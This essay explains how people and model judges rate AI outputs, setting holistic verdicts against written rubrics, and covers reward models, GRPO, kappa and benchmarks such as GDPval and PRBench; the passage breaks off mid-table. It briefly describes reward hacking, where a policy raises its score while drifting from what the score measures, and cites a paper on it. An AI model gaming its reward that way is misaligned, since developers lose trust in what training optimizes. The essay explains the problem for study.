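# Holistic Judgment and Explicit Rubrics in Human Rating of AI Outputs

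## What raters are asked and how their answers train a model

Developers of language models pay people to rate what the models write. They use the ratings to measure how good a model is and to train it to produce more of what raters liked. A rater can give a holistic judgment, which is one overall verdict on an output, or score the output against each item in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. The two methods can give different results about which output is better, and models trained on those results will then learn different things.

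Take an invented case. A person on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A warns that the combination can cause bleeding, suggests paracetamol, advises a call to the doctor and asks what dose the person has in mind. It then adds that a full meal beforehand removes the risk, which is false. Answer B warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol and stops. Someone with a five-item rubric would fill it in like this:

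| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the bleeding risk | 3 | yes | yes |
| Names a safer alternative | 2 | yes | yes |
| Advises asking a doctor | 2 | yes | no |
| Asks about the dose | 1 | yes | no |
| States nothing false | 2 | no | yes |
| **Points out of 10** | | **8** | **7** |

A pharmacist choosing between the two answers picks B. Someone who believes A's last line may take the ibuprofen after lunch and bleed, and good advice earlier in the answer can't make up for that.

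Models were trained on verdicts like the pharmacist's before they were trained on written criteria. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but cannot demonstrate or easily put into a formula. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the approach to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same method. Written criteria came into training mostly through models that rate other models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced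 in 2022, a language model chose between two answers using a short written principle from a list that was the same for every prompt. Lists written for a single prompt became a common training signal only around 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on them in medicine and science and reported gains over training on overall scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen related methods.

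### Three separate choices

People who contrast "rubrics" with "preferences" tend to conflate three decisions. The first is whether the rater gives an overall verdict or scores criteria. The second is how many outputs the rater sees at once. A rater who sees one output gives it an absolute score, such as 6 out of 10, while a rater who sees two makes a pairwise comparison by saying which is better. The third is whether the rater is a person or a model judge, which is a language model that rates outputs in a person's place.

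These decisions are independent of each other. A person can grade one essay overall, or compare two essays on accuracy alone. Constitutional AI had a model judge compare two outputs using a written principle. One of Gunjal and colleagues' baselines had a model judge give a single output an overall score from 1 to 10, with no criteria.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers scored legal work against rubrics and also said which of two pieces of work they preferred. The two tasks differ in both the criteria and the number of outputs being judged, so either difference could explain why lawyers do better at one of them. Gunjal and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the criteria by having the same model judge give one output a 1–10 score, either with or without a rubric to consult. That test concerns a model's use of a rubric, though, and a lawyer or a pharmacist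 may use one quite differently.

The pressure to use models as judges is largely financial. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a model's label at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so if a model judge favors its own style of writing, a tendency researchers have documented, that preference will persist across its labels.

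### Guidelines behind the verdict, judgment inside the criteria

Hardly any real rating scheme relies only on holistic judgment or only on explicit rules. InstructGPT is the standard example of training on overall preferences, yet its roughly 40 contractors worked from detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told them to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, gave examples of each, and explained how to trade one off against another, but also told them to "use your best judgment". For borderline cases, the contractors were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

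The contractors gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the outputs for each prompt from best to worst. The process combined holistic judgment with a checklist, but only the rankings were used to train the model.

A line in the guidelines can change what "better overall" means. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater under the earlier instruction might well have preferred answer A on ibuprofen. So even "holistic" verdicts depend partly on written criteria, and two datasets of overall preferences may record different things. Even the contractors of Christiano and colleagues, who only had to choose between clips,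 first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

Rubrics also require some judgment. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. An early item requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which a rater can check by counting. A later one requires that the response convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which the rater has to judge by impression. A written criterion can also be hard to apply. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content.

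Rubrics also differ in how specific they are to the task. Shan and Shao distinguish a constitution, a set of principles fixed before anyone sees a prompt, from a rubric written for one prompt. For example, "Be accurate" belongs in a constitution, while "Names the bleeding risk" makes sense only for a question about blood thinners.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It has three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples; for InstructGPT, contractors wrote many of these. Second, raters compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human ratings. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them,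 and an algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher.

Training requires scores for far more outputs than any team could read, so the developer needs a reward model to predict how the raters would judge outputs they never saw.

Turning choices into scores takes a rule that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and divides top and bottom by e^(r_A), the result is

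P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards other answers get.

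To fit the reward model, the developer minimizes a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Say an untrained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.4, perhaps because A is longer. It predicts that the pharmacist will choose B with probability sigmoid(−0.6), or 35%. The pharmacist chooses B, so the loss is 1.04. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. Once B's score is one point higher than A's, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

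This calculation leaves out the pharmacist's reason. The reward model is trained only on the fact that B won, and it can learn that false reassurance is bad only if enough other comparisons point the same way. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Some developers let raters mark how much better one output is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Preferring B because it is a little clearer then counts the same as preferring it because A could kill someone.

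Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per sitting by having raters rank four to nine outputs at once. Four outputs yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Treating those pairs as independent examples made the reward model overfit, so they fed in all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward models predicted the choices of raters whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6%. These figures are not far below the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, so there was little room for a much higher score.

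### From criteria to a reward

A rubric needs no reward model of this kind. For each criterion a rater, in practice nearly always a model judge, answers yes or no, and the rubric reward is simple arithmetic:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Answer A gets 0.8 and answer B gets 0.7. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not outweigh a prompt with seven. Some rubrics list faults with negative weights. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an output that avoids such a fault earns the absolute value of the fault's weight. Rewording "states nothing false" (2) as "states something false" (−2) would therefore leave both ibuprofen scores unchanged.

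The rubric in the ibuprofen example is a bad one because it gives the false statement a weight of only 2 points. B would win with any weight above 3, but somebody has to see that in advance. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Suppose the bleeding risk is essential, the alternative and the doctor are important, the dose is optional and the false statement is a pitfall. Answer A still wins, by 0.75 to 0.72. Whoever sets a weight has to guess how much a fault will matter, and how much a false statement matters depends on what it says. A wrong date for the invention of ibuprofen would fail the same criterion as the line about the meal.

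In RLHF the rater judges after reading the outputs, whereas with a rubric most of the judging happens earlier, when the criteria are written, and what remains is checking outputs against them. Language models can also write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had them draft 7 to 20 per prompt from a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. Much of the reason for using models is scale. Their training drew 16 answers to each prompt, from sets of about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass over one set produces about 320,000 answers and requires roughly 2 to 6 million yes/no checks.

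Gunjal and colleagues also tried a design halfway between the two methods. The judge read the whole rubric, with its labels, and then gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The judge weighed the criteria, so nobody had to set numerical weights. Such a judge could in principle mark answer A down severely for the line about the meal, as the pharmacist did. However, the score no longer breaks down into parts that can be inspected.

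### Training the policy on either signal

From here on the two signals go through the same machinery. The policy writes an answer, the answer receives a number, and an algorithm makes answers with high numbers more likely. In both cases the developer normally maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The second term is a penalty based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because either reward is only a stand-in for quality. Optimizing it without restraint can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the policy moves away from what the developer wanted the score to measure.

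Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each answer's reward with a baseline predicted by a separate network, the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of compute to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative that needs less compute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both use for rubric rewards. In GRPO, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer is scored. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

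If four answers to the ibuprofen question receive rubric rewards of 0.8 (A), 0.7 (B), 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6. Subtracting that average and dividing by the standard deviation gives A about +1.26 and B about +0.63, so training pushes toward A twice as hard as toward B. In the basic version of GRPO, that push applies equally to every token (roughly, every word) of the answer. The policy therefore becomes more likely to warn about bleeding, but also more likely to write the false claim that a meal removes the risk, even though A lost two points for the failed criterion.

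Suppose the rubric is replaced by a reward model trained on pharmacists' judgments, which scores the same four answers at 0.2 for A, 1.2 for B, and −0.4 and −1.0 for the others. Normalized within the group, B's score is about +1.48 and A's is +0.25, so B gets most of the reinforcement. A is still above the group average, so training also slightly reinforces its false sentence. Training would discourage A only if A scored lower or the other answers scored higher.

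The example also shows that GRPO turns any reward into a comparison. The effect of a rubric reward of 0.8 depends on the scores of the policy's other answers, even though 0.8 looks like an absolute grade. If all four answers had scored 0.8, the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

Either signal can be used with more than one algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Shan and Shao point out that rubric scores, like human choices, can supply those pairs.

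### Reliability, validity and kappa

The usefulness of ratings depends on their inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters give the same output the same rating, and their validity, which is how well they measure the quality the developer wants to measure. The ibuprofen rubric has excellent reliability, because ten careful people would probably fill in the table identically and put A first, but if the pharmacist is right, all ten would be wrong.

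Reliability is the easier of the two to measure, but the most obvious measure, the percentage of answers on which raters agree, can mislead. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 answers. Both pass 80 and both fail 5. The first rater alone passes 8, and the second alone passes 7. They agree on 85 answers, but the first rater passed 88 in total and the second passed 87, and two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers.

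Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Both raters would pass an answer by chance with probability 0.88 × 0.87, or 0.766, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13, or 0.016. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), which comes to 0.31 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the two raters are less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

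The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. If the two raters had both passed 43 answers, both failed 42, and split the other 15 as before, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70. A low kappa may therefore mean that the raters were careless, or that nearly all the answers were fine and there were few failures to agree about. This makes figures from different studies hard to compare. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a choice between two options with even odds, kappa would be roughly 0.45, but the raters could also mark ties, so this is only an approximation.

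Kappa doesn't measure validity. Yang and colleagues warn that raters who agree closely may have settled on the same surface cues, such as length, that are only loosely related to quality. Checking validity requires a standard from outside the ratings, which many fields lack. Mathematics problems have right answers, but a legal brief can be excellent and still lose because the facts were bad, so the court's decision is weak evidence of how well the lawyer wrote it. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model write each piece of legal work at three quality levels, controlled by the prompt, and checked which rating method recovered the intended order. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. Even so, a rating method can look valid on work that was deliberately made worse and do less well on the mistakes that models make unprompted.

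## The case for holistic judgment

Philosophers, psychologists and examiners worked out most of the argument for overall verdicts before language models existed, while thinking about faces, weights and school essays. They held that people can recognize good work without being able to say what makes it good, and that people compare two things more reliably than they grade one. They also held that criteria fixed in advance leave out what matters in a particular case, and that asking for reasons can make a judgment worse. If all of this is right, a developer should show a competent person two complete outputs and ask only which is better.

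### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick a familiar face out of a thousand without being able to say how. He called this tacit knowledge, meaning what a person can recognize or do but cannot fully put into words.

Polanyi thought his point held even when police gave witnesses a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which they could assemble a fair likeness. The witness still has to match each picture to the face they remember, and cannot say how they do it. A rubric has the same limitation. A rater scoring the museum rubric's item on intrigue and mystery still has to recognize those qualities, even though the item covers only part of the overall judgment. But the police pictures did produce a likeness, which is enough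 for many purposes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much is lost in seven creative fields.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea into modern AI training by teaching a one-legged simulated robot to backflip, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. They slightly overstated the difficulty when they presented the backflip as a behavior that nobody quite knew how to reward by formula. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward as a baseline, which increased with the number of flips the robot managed in a given time. The backflip was still awkward to specify, which is a practical reason to ask people, though a weaker claim than Polanyi's.

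Another of their robots, a four-legged one called Ant, is a better example. Its programmed reward already included a bonus for staying upright. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and training on those choices worked significantly better than training on choices computed from the programmed reward. The raters apparently saw something in uprightness that the formula missed. But they were applying a written criterion, and the experiment compares human judgment only with a formula, which is a weaker alternative than a plain-English rubric read by a person or a language model.

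Polanyi's argument also depends on raters sharing the knowledge they can't state, just as people who know a face agree on whose it is. If each pharmacist had a different sense of what makes a good answer, a model trained on their choices would learn only a blend of their tastes.

### Comparing instead of grading

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave comparison a mathematical form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone supposed that a person's impression of a thing varies a little from one look to the next, along a bell curve around some average, and that the person picks whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the averages are m_A and m_B, the spreads are s_A and s_B, and the two impressions vary independently, then

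P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With both spreads at 1 and the averages one point apart, A wins 76% of the time. Run backward, the formula turns shares of choices into distances between things, although nobody ever gave any of them a number. The Bradley-Terry rule behind reward models yields nearly the same curve.

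In *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Pollitt (2012) proposed using comparative judgement in schools. Instead of marking essays, examiners would say only which of two was better, while software chose the pairs and built the scale. One attraction is that a comparison cancels out the examiner's strictness. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality, the rater's leniency and some noise. Of two answers about ibuprofen, A deserves a 5 and B a 7. A strict pharmacist, who takes two points off everything, sees only B and gives it 5. A lenient colleague, who adds a point to everything, sees only A and gives it 6. A scores higher, though either pharmacist would have put B first after seeing both.

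Holistic comparisons must still be repeated to be reliable. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. A developer who pays for only one comparison per output gets a much less reliable rating of each output, and has to hope that the reward model averages out the errors across many outputs.

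Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons largely for Thurstone's reason, having found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on movements like the backflip. But their experiment comparing the two methods replaced the raters with a program that knew the true reward, so it didn't test human consistency. They trained reward models on either the program's comparisons or its scores. Neither was consistently better for Atari games, but comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact values were hard to predict. So comparisons can make a reward model easier to fit even when the rater never makes a mistake.

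None of this favors *overall* verdicts, because two pharmacists' leniency also cancels when they compare A and B on accuracy alone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of a company that tests AI models, describes comparisons of this kind in AA-Briefcase, a test built from long business projects. Model judges see two submissions and decide which has the deeper and better-structured analysis, and in separate comparisons they decide which looks more professional. Someone who believes in written criteria can therefore accept everything in Thurstone and Pollitt, and even the advantage that Yang and colleagues found for comparisons in legal work, and still compare one criterion at a time. The case for holism has to rest on the other premises.

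Comparing also has a cost that grading avoids: the better of two dangerous answers still wins.

### Criteria fixed before the work exists

Universities usually give students the marking criteria along with the assignment. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that this practice can distort grades. An outstanding essay may earn only decent marks on the listed criteria, while another may do well on each of them and still be weak as a whole. The criteria overlap, and markers interpret them differently. Experienced markers also know far more considerations than any list could hold, and most of these come to mind only when something in the work prompts them. Sadler proposed judging the whole first and then naming the criteria that explain the judgment.

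This is a conceptual argument, and it is weaker for rubrics written for a single prompt, because their writer has read the question. If the person on a blood thinner mentions drinking a bottle of wine a night, the writer can add a criterion about paracetamol and the liver. But the writer can't foresee everything a model might put in its answer. The claim that a full meal removes the risk is one of many possible false reassurances, and nobody would list them all. A catch-all criterion such as "contains nothing dangerous" would cover them, but applying it would take holistic judgment, because the rater would have to read the whole answer for danger.

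### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can make judgments worse comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In the study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated with the experts' at about 0.55 on average, compared with about 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

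In a second experiment, which comes closer to rating with a rubric, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses. They asked some students to analyze their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, whether or not it matters, while people who rate many attributes end up seeing less difference between the options.

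This finding may not apply to professionals. The students were novices, and reflecting on reasons is most likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject. Wilson and Schooler also measured the students' judgment against that of trained experts, who had scored the jams on a list of characteristics such as sweetness, bitterness and aroma. The experts were therefore using something like a rubric, while the students who did badly were making up their criteria as they went.

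Later replications more firmly support a related effect on memory for faces. Alogna and colleagues (2014), in a *Registered Replication Report* involving more than twenty laboratories, had people watch a video of a robbery and then either describe the robber or do an unrelated task. Describing the robber just before a lineup cut correct identifications by 16 percentage points, while doing so twenty minutes earlier cut them by only 4. This fits Polanyi's example well, though recognizing a face is a different task from judging a legal memo. If the effect carries over, raters should give their verdict before they explain it, as Sadler also advised.

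### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI used this kind of judgment on a large scale in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a finished piece of work. Grading centered on 220 of these tasks. Other people in the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote detailed justifications. A comparison took over an hour on average.

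One task asks an audio technician for a one-page stage plot for a touring band. Some qualities of a good plot are easy to list, such as the numbering specified in the prompt, with monitor wedges counted counterclockwise from stage right. It is harder to write a criterion for whether a crew at an unfamiliar venue could set up from the page at a glance, but a working technician can see whether they could. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their graders often weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

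The comparisons were only partly blind because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement. That figure isn't corrected for chance. If graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, kappa, which does correct for chance, is only about 0.4. Agreement was highest on the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement is also higher when one side nearly always wins.

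The rankings alone also hid important differences. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with 47.6% of its deliverables beating or tying the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues learned from the written justifications that Claude stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. To find out how bad the losses were, they had other professionals review cases that GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers most often called GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% they thought the model's version was better.

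Scores have since risen steeply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a later model, lists no GDPval score. Comparison with human work no longer separates models well when they nearly always match or beat it, and Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested using stronger models as the baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another on the same tasks. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1866, effectively tied with Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857, since a nine-point lead predicts winning about 51% of comparisons. A panel of models judges these comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence of what professionals would prefer. In the original study, OpenAI's automated grader agreed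 with professionals 66% of the time, and less often on OpenAI's own strongest models.

GDPval is also an incomplete test of Polanyi's premise, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge.

### Which raters have earned their intuitions

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses use it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain cues worth learning and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess masters and fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, regardless of experience. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right,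 because people without the skill can feel just as sure.

Polanyi's premise therefore holds for only some raters. A pharmacist who tells a thousand patients to avoid ibuprofen seldom learns which of them would have bled. The pharmacist's sense that an answer is dangerous comes mostly from textbooks and trials, which are already written down. When a rater like this prefers B, a rubric could probably capture why.

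Defenders of holistic judgment can reply that many professionals do get regular feedback. A programmer sees a test fail within minutes of making a mistake, and an editor hears from readers the same day. Much of GDPval consists of ordinary deliverables that a client or supervisor sends back when they are wrong. A practitioner's overall verdict on such work probably contains knowledge that no rubric would.

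The reply is good, but it applies to particular qualities rather than whole professions. Kahneman and Klein stressed that the same person can have real skill in one part of a job and none in another. A lawyer finds out quickly whether a partner can follow a memo, but may wait ten years to find out whether a clause holds up in court. An overall verdict combines judgments of both qualities without showing how much each contributed.

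Professionals' cues can also mislead them about AI outputs. They learned those cues mostly from other people's work, where careful formatting and careful content tend to go together because both take effort. Models can produce careful formatting without careful content. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 percentage points by instructing it to check its work, mostly for layout and file formats. The graders weren't necessarily wrong, since a better-looking document may well be a better document. But raters can't learn from human drafts how often a polished AI draft contains an invented figure. They could learn that if developers told them afterwards which errors they had missed.

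## The case for explicit rubrics

The oldest evidence for rubrics comes from psychologists who compared experts' overall judgments with simple scoring formulas. The formulas usually predicted at least as well as the experts, even when nobody had tuned the weights.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained people with statistical formulas. Both used the same facts about a person, such as test scores and past grades, to predict an outcome that researchers could check later. The formulas generally did better. Ten years later, Meehl knew of only one study in which the people did better, and a colleague disputed it.

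In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reported on 136 studies and found that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgment. Grove and four other colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and people were substantially better in 6–16%, so experts often did as well as a formula but seldom did much better.

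Statisticians had fitted the weights in these formulas to past outcomes, which a rubric's author can rarely do. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the fitting mattered little. Psychology professors at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of their graduate students. The admissions committee's original opinions correlated with these later ratings at only 0.19, though Dawes could use just 23 students for that comparison. A fitted formula using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.38. The sum of the three, once they were put on a common scale, reached 0.48.

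People can weight criteria differently and still give similar scores. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated criteria on the same scale. One person scores work as 2X + Y and another as X + 2Y, so they disagree about which criterion matters more. Their scores still correlate at (2×1 + 1×2) / (2² + 1²), or 0.8. Weights fitted to data also pick up chance patterns, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 observations per criterion before they do better than equal weights on new cases.

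Formulas also do better because they are consistent. A formula applies the same weights to every file, while a person's weights drift with the previous file, the time of day and whatever detail stands out. In one study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average. Researchers then fitted a formula to each student's predictions and used it in place of the student. The average correlation rose to 0.50, and every formula predicted better than the student it was based on. When Dawes and a colleague drew the weights at random, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against, the formulas averaged 0.51. The students' own weights were apparently no better than random ones, and nearly all the gain came from applying the same weights every time.

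The closest parallel to rating with a rubric is a study of Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded specific features, and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings were essentially unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. With a rubric, experts still decide what to look for, but the overall rating comes from adding up the scores for each feature.

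Adding scores has a weakness that these studies were unlikely to reveal. It lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which is reasonable for grades and test scores. In the ibuprofen example, with equal weights, answer A meets four of the five criteria and answer B meets three, so A wins despite its dangerous falsehood. A formula can be more accurate than a person on average across thousands of outputs and still badly misjudge a harmful one.

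### When there is no outcome to check

In all of these studies, an outcome such as a grade or a death showed who was right. Developers who rate open-ended AI outputs usually have no such outcome, so they can show that a rubric is more consistent than a pharmacist's holistic judgment but not that it is more accurate.

The tasks also differ, because the formulas mostly used facts that somebody had already turned into numbers, while a person scoring an AI answer has to decide whether it "names the bleeding risk" clearly enough. Dawes's results provide little evidence about how well people make that decision.

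Dawes defended explicit rules even where the outcome can't be measured. Graduate admissions ultimately aim at something like a fulfilling career, which nobody can define well and which would take decades to observe. A committee still has some idea which qualities help, and Dawes saw no reason to combine them by intuition.

Explicit criteria helped Denver choose a new police bullet. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. While both sides argued about particular bullets, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish. The policymakers gave three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers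 couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and the city adopted it.

No outcome validated that choice, and equal weighting was a value judgment. But the new bullet beat the old one on every criterion, so any positive weights would have favored it. The parties could see this because they had separated what they wanted from what the bullets did. A developer can similarly let patients or policymakers help decide what a medical answer should contain, then ask pharmacists whether each answer contains it.

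The stronger argument for a rubric is that it records the reasons for a rating, which gives people a chance to find a criterion with the wrong weight. Consistency alone is a weaker argument, because averaging many ratings cancels raters' random errors but not the systematic error that a wrong weight causes.

### Rubrics written by professionals

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known set of expert rubrics for AI outputs. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, about ten per conversation. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

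Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied the same scoring method to law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work or their clients' questions, with 10 to 30 criteria for each task and 19,356 in all. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything a grader needed to know. The expert writing the rubric gave each criterion one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range, on an overall scale from −10 to 10. A second expert reviewed and edited the rubric. An independent expert later marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree" with a short justification, and 93.9% of the criteria were marked "agree".

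The score is

(weights of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive weights).

An answer loses points for committing a listed fault but gains none for avoiding it. Suppose a pharmacist uses this scale for the ibuprofen question and gives 10 points for naming the bleeding risk, 6 for the alternative, 6 for advising a doctor and 2 for asking about the dose. The false claim about the meal could hurt someone, so it counts as critically detrimental, at −9. Answer A then scores (24 − 9) / 24, or 0.63, and answer B scores 16 / 24, or 0.67, so B now wins. If the pharmacist had classed the claim as "incorrect facts", one level down, the penalty would have been at most 7 and A would have won again.

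To test the grading, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several model judges mark two models' answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. On macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, both the experts and the models scored higher than those reported for HealthBench. A model judge can therefore stand in for a second expert on this task. However, a kappa of 0.59 is well short of perfect agreement, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

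### Training on criteria

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for their most informative comparison. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. A model judge supplied the reward in every version. What varied was whether it had a rubric and whether a good reference answer had gone into the process:

| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
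|---|---|---|
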